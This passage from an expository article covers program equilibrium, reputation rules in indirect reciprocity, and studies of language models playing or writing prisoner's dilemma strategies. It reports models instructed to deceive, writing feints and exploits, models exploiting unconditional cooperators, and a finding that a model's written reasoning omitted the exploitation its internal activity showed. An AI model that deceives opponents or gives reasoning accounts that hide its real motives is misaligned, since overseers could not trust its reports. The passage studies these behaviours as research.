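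The other four simulate their opponents. One, named TitForTatBot in the paper, follows JusticeBot's rule. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, and among these eight only CooperateBot qualifies. DBot does the opposite of whatever its opponent does to DefectBot, so it exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with DefectBot. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot and otherwise looks for signs that the opponent will cooperate.

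The team drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mixture of the eight equally likely, and followed each until it settled. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium.

| Programs left at the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and JusticeBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and JusticeBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

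Once the exploiters had gone, CooperateBot, JusticeBot and DupocBot all earned 2, so selection no longer favoured any of them over the others. CooperateBot's survival in 962 runs and JusticeBot's in 985 therefore don't show that either was a good design. DupocBot was the only one of the three to survive in every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a fully cooperative equilibrium in this population requires at least one ninth DupocBots. With these payoffs, DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from the other two survivors, so it stays out only if CooperateBots make up no more than two thirds of the population. OBot earns 2 from each CooperateBot, 3 from each JusticeBot and nothing from DupocBot, so it stays out only if there are at most two JusticeBots for every DupocBot. At the limit of both conditions, the population is six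 ninths CooperateBots, two ninths JusticeBots and one ninth DupocBots, which can't be exploited and whose presence keeps the other two safe.

The replicator dynamics leave out chance, so the experiment shows where a population arrives but not whether it would stay there. In a finite population, the shares of the three survivors would drift until CooperateBots passed two thirds or JusticeBots outnumbered DupocBots by more than two to one. An exploiter could then return and restart the cycles that Imhof and colleagues described.

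A second limitation is that none of the evolving populations included PrudentBot. The paper does work out how a PrudentBot with limited proofs would play the other programs, so we can estimate how it would have fared. It would exploit CooperateBot, and it and JusticeBot would defect against each other. Whether it would cooperate with DupocBot depends on the unsolved question about the length of consistency proofs. If the two defect against each other, PrudentBot does no better than DefectBot in the final populations. If they cooperate, PrudentBot could invade any final population with more than twice as many CooperateBots as JusticeBots. CooperateBot's survival in 96 per cent of runs may therefore be partly due to the absence of its most capable exploiter.

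The team varied the list of programs to see how much the results depended on it. Removing CupodBot made no difference. Adding two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named target, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. DefectBot earns 3 against the troll that targets DupocBot, while DupocBot earns nothing against it. In a few populations DupocBot became so rare that it almost never met its own copy, the only opponent that could give it a positive payoff, and 23 populations were still defecting when the team stopped. Adding two more programs, including CIMCIC, brought the share back to 100 per cent. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but the troll checks for DupocBot's exact text and so cooperates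 with CIMCIC.

The unsolved question about proofs could also have the opposite answer, in which case DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot. Assuming that answer lowered the figure for the original eight to 95.9 per cent. In the remaining 41 populations, DupocBot was returning, but extremely slowly.

In the other main experiment, each program received a probability for every program on the list instead of being told exactly which opponent it faced. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least some threshold, called its caution. Transparency was the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The information came either as behavioural signals, which made programs with similar moves hard to tell apart, or as syntactic signals, which did the same for programs with similar code. The table gives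 the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges where DupocBot, JusticeBot, EBot and CupodBot alternated and about a fifth of matches ended in mutual cooperation. The sharp thresholds hold for only one answer to the question about proofs. With the other answer, populations still settle on cooperation at high transparency, but for cautious programs cooperation also appears and disappears at lower levels.

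### Judging players by how they treat others

JusticeBot decides how to treat an opponent by looking at how that opponent treats another player. Biologists call the same idea indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps someone who has helped others and expects a third party to return the favour. The usual model is a game in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. The two may never meet again, so the donor gains from helping only if other people learn of it.

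Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest rule in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). Each player has a public score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Donors help recipients whose score is high enough. In simulations, these discriminating donors could drive out defectors, but with mutation the population again cycled through discriminating donors, unconditional cooperators and defectors.

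Image scoring is flawed because it ignores why a donor refused. A donor loses as many points for refusing to help a defector as for refusing to help an honest neighbour. Suppose a player has a good image if it helped last time and a bad one if it did not, and that 10 per cent of the population always refuse and begin with a bad image. The others begin with a good image and help only players who have one. In the first round, a tenth of these discriminating donors meet a defector, refuse, and acquire a bad image. In the next round, donors who refuse to help them acquire a bad image too. The share of discriminating donors with a good image falls by a tenth in every round, and after ten rounds only 35 per cent still have one.

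Punishing defectors is therefore expensive under image scoring, and a donor who cares about its own score would do better to help them.

The fix is to judge an action by who received it. Under a rule called standing, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, a player loses its good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so it can refuse to help a defector without losing it. Stern judging, which Jorge Pacheco, Francisco Santos and Fabio Chalub named in 2006, also blames a player for helping someone in bad standing.

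Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for such rules systematically in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). They let a judgement depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and what the donor did. That makes eight situations, each of which a rule can call good or bad, so there are 256 ways of judging. Combined with the 16 possible ways for a donor to act on the two reputations, this gives 4,096 candidates. Eight of them stood out for keeping cooperation high and resisting invasion, and researchers now call these the leading eight. They agree on most judgements:

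| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Helping makes the donor | Refusing makes the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | good or bad, depending on the rule | good |
| Bad | Bad | good or bad, depending on the rule | good or bad, depending on the rule |

The eight rules are the possible combinations of the three entries that vary. All eight let a player with a bad reputation restore it by helping a good player, and all approve of a good player who refuses to help a bad one. Image scoring disapproves of that refusal. The simplest form of standing sets all three varying entries to "good". Stern judging approves of refusing a bad recipient and disapproves of helping one, whatever the donor's own reputation.

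### Public and private reputations

The leading eight strategies work well when everyone in the population holds the same opinion of each player, as Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed. Everyone soon regards a defector as bad, so a donor can refuse to help it without losing reputation or giving up any payoff.

Players seldom all share the same opinion of one another. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and colleagues let each player keep its own opinion of every other player, miss some interactions and misread others. Most of the leading eight strategies became unstable once players misperceived interactions. Even when one of them did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

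Stern judging shows how a small error grows. Suppose that two observers watch a donor and that each misreads the action with probability e. If they agree about the recipient and both see the action correctly, they agree about the donor. If they disagree about the recipient, they judge the same action in opposite ways and so disagree about the donor too. Let a be the probability that two observers agree about a player. After every player has acted once, it becomes

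a′ = ½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2e)².

For any error rate e between 0 and 1, agreement falls towards one half, the level expected by chance. With an error rate of 5 per cent, it drops from 100 per cent to 56 per cent in ten rounds. Since an observer approves of a donor only if the two of them agree about the recipient, each player eventually looks good to about half the others, however it behaves. A defector then receives as much help as anyone else without giving any.

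Simple standing does better because every observer approves of helping, whatever they think of the recipient, so each act of help brings their opinions of the donor back together. Yuma Fujimoto and Ohtsuki proved in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) that when opinions are private, cooperation can be stable under simple standing but never under stern judging. Another remedy is for observers to judge a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own. Arunas Radzvilavicius, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (2019) that this kind of empathy increases cooperation and can evolve.

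### How far JusticeBot resembles these rules

JusticeBot and the reputation rules both discourage players from mistreating someone who can't retaliate, by giving third parties a reason to retaliate instead. A player can get around either one by behaving well only where its behavior will be judged. The selective cooperator does this with JusticeBot, and a donor who helps only in front of witnesses does it in a community.

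JusticeBot's rule is closer to image scoring than to standing, because it checks only whether the opponent cooperated, not why it might have refused. It avoids the collapse that image scoring suffers because it ignores the opponent's record and instead considers a hypothetical match between the opponent and CooperateBot, which has never refused anyone. A JusticeBot that has just punished ten PrudentBots still cooperates with CooperateBot in that match, so it still receives cooperation from other JusticeBots.

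For the same reason, private information does much less harm to JusticeBots. They all run nearly the same trial, so they reach the same verdict without sharing information. If two of them use differently written CooperateBots, an opponent that recognises only one of the texts can make them disagree. But neither verdict depends on an earlier verdict, so the disagreement doesn't spread to other players the way it does under stern judging.

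The analogy with the donor's game fails because punishing lowers JusticeBot's own payoff. A donor who refuses to help a defector saves c and, under the leading eight, doesn't harm their own reputation. The donor gives up nothing, since the help they receive comes from other people. JusticeBot plays against the program it punishes, which would have cooperated with a FairBot, so it loses R − P each time. Nothing makes up for this loss, because FairBots and other JusticeBots treat a JusticeBot the same way they treat a FairBot.

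One way to close that gap, based on stern judging, is to punish programs that cooperate with exploiters as well as the exploiters themselves. A stern JusticeBot would defect against any program that cooperates with PrudentBot, so FairBot would lose the advantage it gets from not punishing PrudentBot. But CooperateBot also cooperates with PrudentBot, so without a special exception, a stern JusticeBot would defect against the program it was meant to protect, and ordinary JusticeBots would then defect against the stern version. Simple standing avoids this problem because it never treats cooperation as grounds for punishment, but for the same reason it doesn't punish FairBot.

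## Language models as players and as authors of programs

Every player so far has been a fixed program, either written by a person or found by a computer search. Researchers have also used large language models, which companies train to predict text and then to follow instructions. Some researchers ask a model to write a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs. Others describe the game to a model in a prompt and ask it for a move in each round.

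### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models could understand programs for the repeated game. They took 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds of a match. They checked the answers by running the matches. JusticeBot also tests programs against CooperateBot, but it runs the match, while the models had to predict the result from the code.

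The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, classified 87.6 per cent of the programs correctly. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still classified 84.2 per cent correctly, so it did not depend on labels such as "TitForTat". Weaker models needed a prompt to reason step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. All the models were less accurate on programs that moved at random.

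Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a model able to recognise a conditional cooperator could decide to cooperate with it. Their test doesn't quite establish that ability, because CooperateBot, tit for tat and grim trigger all pass it, as would a selective cooperator that defects against everyone except CooperateBot. PrudentBot distinguishes CooperateBot from the conditional cooperators by checking how a program plays against DefectBot, but the benchmark doesn't include this check.

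In a second experiment, the same researchers had Kimi-K2, an open-weights model, write programs for both sides. In each match, two programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each received the other's source code as input. Between matches, each author saw the opposing program and wrote a new one, for a total of ten matches. The researchers gave each author one of three goals: to earn as many points as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins meant for each other.

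Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one. Authors with the deceptive goal made the most attempts to exploit a weakness, and only they wrote feints with any frequency. Authors with the cooperative goal mostly wrote defences and lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. The deceptive authors did not substantially outscore their opponents.

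The programs did most of their code-reading in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they then became simpler as the language models writing them settled on variants of tit for tat. Ten rounds of moves reveal a lot about an opponent, so a program can do well without analysing that opponent's code. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to go by, so the models would have had more reason to write something like FairBot.

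Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not enter CooperateBot or DefectBot as opponents in these matches. A plain tit for tat would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds and earn 30 of a possible 50 points. The deceptive programs' behavior is harder to guess, but running the finished programs against both bots would reveal it with little effort.

The researchers also used the average payoffs in a replicator model that began with equal numbers of the three types. In the Coin Game, the authors who maximised points took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative authors was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

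Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read an opponent's code, write a program in response and revise it using test results. The finished program did not read the opponent's code itself. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly found the best joint outcome. Their performance was unstable in a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together. There was nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator in any of these tasks, because the coordination games gave both players the same payoff and neither agent could collect food alone. The paper discusses FairBot as background but does not include a prisoner's dilemma experiment.

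### Recent models against CooperateBot

More researchers have asked models to choose the moves themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played ten-round matches against 13 fixed strategies, among them CooperateBot and DefectBot. The prompt gave the number of rounds and labelled the two moves with neutral letters such as J and F.

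Anthropic's four larger models always cooperated with CooperateBot and cooperated much less often with DefectBot. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with CooperateBot in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in every round earns 50.

The risk of setting off a grim trigger could explain why these models cooperated in the early rounds, but not why they cooperated in round ten and gave up the last 2 points, unless they didn't take the end of the match into account at all. The evidence is thin, because this result rests on only four matches. Affonso ran one match per opponent for each of the more expensive models.

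His figures for all opponents together cover more play. They pool ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperates after opponent cooperates | Cooperates after opponent defects | Cooperates in round 9 | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
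| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit for tat and did not change its behaviour at the end. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half in round ten, so it defected at the end against some opponents it had been cooperating with. If the 100 per cent figure is exact for Sonnet too, it kept cooperating with CooperateBot while exploiting others.

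Gemini 3 Pro defected against every opponent in the last round, including CooperateBot, from which it took at least the 2 extra points available then. Its behaviour in earlier rounds is consistent with a strategy of taking extra points only when doing so doesn't risk retaliation.

GPT-5 Nano defected almost all the time. It would earn close to 50 points from CooperateBot but only about 14 from tit for tat, compared with 30 if they had cooperated throughout. Like DefectBot, it exploits CooperateBot without having to recognise it. A model that played like PrudentBot would defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with tit for tat. Affonso describes models that cooperate with both and models that defect against both, and neither group plays like PrudentBot.

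### A model that works out whom it is facing

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) looks more closely at the decisions of one fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning. The model played 50 matches each against CooperateBot, DefectBot, a random player, tit for tat and grim trigger. Each match lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round. It saw up to ten previous rounds and had to infer what kind of opponent it faced.

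The team cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and posed a multiple-choice question about which of the five opponents it was playing. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, and did the same for its choice of move. Against CooperateBot, the averages at the end of each round's reasoning were:

| Rounds | Probability given to CooperateBot | Probability of defecting |
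|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 11–20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 21–30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In one match, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, which earned it 136 points instead of the 90 it would have earned by always cooperating. In round 14 of another match, it wrote that "regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated", and about five sentences later its probability of defecting rose sharply. Across all the matches, the model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did.

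This model recognised CooperateBot and exploited it, but it was inclined to defect against almost every opponent. In the last ten rounds, it defected with probability 0.93 against both grim trigger and the random player, and 0.73 against tit for tat. After a run of mutual defection, it often misidentified tit for tat as DefectBot and kept defecting. It would probably have exploited CooperateBot in most rounds even without recognising it.

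Its early defections were not a bad bet. With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, mutual cooperation is worth an expected 10 points from the current round on. Defecting for good is worth 16.7 against CooperateBot and 7.3 against a grim trigger or tit for tat. If an opponent that has always cooperated must be one of these three, permanent defection beats permanent cooperation when the chance of CooperateBot is above two sevenths. All three were equally common in the experiment, so the chance was one third. (The model did not know that, and testing with a single defection would have been cheaper against tit for tat.)

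### Earlier models

Experiments with older models are now mainly of historical interest, partly because companies replace their models so often. The first to attract wide attention was Elif Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. In one match, GPT-4 faced a player that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 responded by defecting for the rest of the match, exploiting what was by then in effect a CooperateBot. A grim trigger would have made the same moves as punishment, so the match doesn't show whether GPT-4 had recognized that it could exploit its opponent. The paper points out that defecting can be the best choice against a player known to cooperate unconditionally.

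Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected at random, at rates that varied by condition. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving while the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated.

Llama 3 thus made an exception for the opponent it could have gained the most by exploiting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting instead of cooperating against a player that ignores one's moves gains 2 points when that player cooperates and 1 when it defects, so the total gain is largest against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. A player trying only to maximize its points would have no reason to spare CooperateBot alone, unless it expected retaliation.

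Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into evolutionary tournaments with ten standard strategies. The strategies included a random player but neither CooperateBot nor DefectBot. After each phase, high-scoring players became more common. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was.

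| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the third tournament, GPT-4o mini behaved almost like a CooperateBot, and Gemini exploited it. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Gemini could do this without identifying a cooperator, because the matches were so short that defection was the better policy even against a grim trigger, the harshest punisher. Defecting throughout earned an average of 5.3 points against it, compared with 4 for cooperating.

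The longer matches are more informative about exploitation. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often a model returned to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator. They describe Gemini as ready to keep exploiting such opponents, while Claude 3 Haiku often returned to cooperation even after a successful defection. This measure is close to a test with CooperateBot, except that many of the opponents would retaliate in the next round.

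These styles changed between versions of each company's models. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3.

How often a model cooperates also depends on the game and its opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 per cent of the time in the longest of Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches but 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. In a tournament where most of the other players were language models, it cooperated 92.5 per cent of the time. A single cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of opponents.

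### When models know how a partner treated others

Researchers have also studied whether language models respond, as JusticeBot does, to how a player treats others. Most of these experiments use the donor game from research on indirect reciprocity.

In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), groups of language model agents played the donor game over many generations. Donors had some information about the recipient's past behaviour, and successful agents passed on their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with the highest average scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Letting donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's raised scores only in the Claude groups.

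The average donation may be high because donors withheld help from recipients who gave little, or because nearly everyone was generous regardless of how recipients had behaved. One way to tell is to compare how much the same donor gives to a recipient who refused to help a generous player and to one who refused to help a selfish player. Under the reputation rules that biologists favour, only the recipient who refused the generous player deserves to lose help.

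Models can also cooperate because others may punish them for defecting. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes groups of agents who change partners after every round and can pass on gossip. In one example, a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent reasoned that defecting would gain it 1 point immediately but give it a bad reputation, which would cut what it received from others from 5 points to 0 per round, so it cooperated. JusticeBot's author hopes to have the same effect on other authors. The example doesn't show whether the agent would itself refuse to help an exploiter.

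*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports that 21 models largely agreed on how to judge people's treatment of someone with a good reputation, but differed on whether it was right to help someone with a bad one. The leading eight reputation rules also differ on that case. So models may agree that exploiting a good player is wrong without agreeing on what a third party should do about it.

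A simple, direct test of JusticeBot's rule would be to show a model the records of two players, one that cooperated with CooperateBot and one that exploited it, and then have the model play both. If both players cooperated with the model, any difference in its moves would come from how they had treated CooperateBot.

### Why a model might spare CooperateBot

The training text of language models includes many accounts of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments and of tit for tat, which cooperates with CooperateBot. A model may therefore play tit for tat because it recognises the game, without calculating what would earn most against CooperateBot.

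In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised the repeated prisoner's dilemma although the prompt did not name it, and Mistral-Nemo wrote that it would play tit for tat. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation brought three years in prison and mutual defection only one. A lone defector went free, and a lone cooperator got five years. Defecting was now better for each player and for both together. The table shows how often each model still cooperated in the first round.

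| Model | Cooperated when reasoning first | Cooperated when answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 30% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 85% | 100% |

Reasoning made GPT-4o's choices worse because it let the model recognise the game and apply the usual advice. Affonso labels the moves with neutral letters so that the word "cooperate" doesn't influence the model, but a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

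Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models could not have relied on memory, because the length of the matches was uncertain and some opponents were other language models. Those conditions rule out copying a memorised sequence of moves, but the models could still have applied the textbook rule that cooperation scores better in long matches and defection in short ones.

The stated goal may also matter. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, and in the DeepSeek experiment the model was asked which action best served its long-run interest. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so on a large scale. A model that hasn't been told that only points count may not treat cooperating with CooperateBot as a loss.

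Equal concern for every opponent's points can't explain cooperation with CooperateBot, just as it couldn't explain FairBot's moves. With Affonso's standard payoffs, a model that cared enough about its opponents' points to cooperate with CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot, but the larger Claude models mostly defected against DefectBot.

Three explanations remain plausible. The model may not have noticed that it could defect safely. Its training may have given it a habit of returning cooperation. Or it may treat exploiting a cooperative player as unfair. The Claude models' explanations of their moves mention fairness two to three times as often as those of other companies' models, which seems to support the third explanation. But a model can learn to talk about fairness as easily as it learns to be polite. Written reasoning is also incomplete. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube decoded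 the DeepSeek model's internal activity and found words related to exploitation in many rounds where its written reasoning never used them.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) provides some evidence that models cooperate out of habit. Gao and Raffo told models that their partner would change every round, and the partners had no memory, so cooperating could not bring a later reward. Several openly available models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people in comparable experiments. Their partners had done nothing to earn this cooperation, so it is hard to explain as a view about what cooperators deserve.

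An experimenter could separate the three explanations by changing what the model knows about its opponent. In the first version of the test, the experimenter would tell the model that the opponent is a program that cooperates in every round, whatever the model does. In the second, the experimenter would add that nobody receives the opponent's points.

| What the prompt states | Had not noticed the gain | Habit of returning cooperation | View about fairness |
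|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the opponent | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| The opponent always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| It always cooperates, and nobody receives its points | defects | cooperates | probably defects |

The prediction in the last cell is the least certain, since someone might think it unfair to exploit even a program that has nothing to lose. Adding a version in which a named person receives the opponent's points would help. A model acting from habit should make the same moves whoever gets the points, while concern about fairness should be strongest when a person would lose out. Every version should state the model's goal in the same words, but the experimenter would need to vary the rest of the wording, because telling a model that its opponent always cooperates could sound like a hint to defect.

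The DeepSeek team's method can test the first explanation without giving the model a hint. If a model's answers show that it has identified CooperateBot and it still cooperates in a round it knows is the last, it has not simply failed to recognise its opponent. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold for their leading models. Outsiders would have to rely on changing the prompt for those models.
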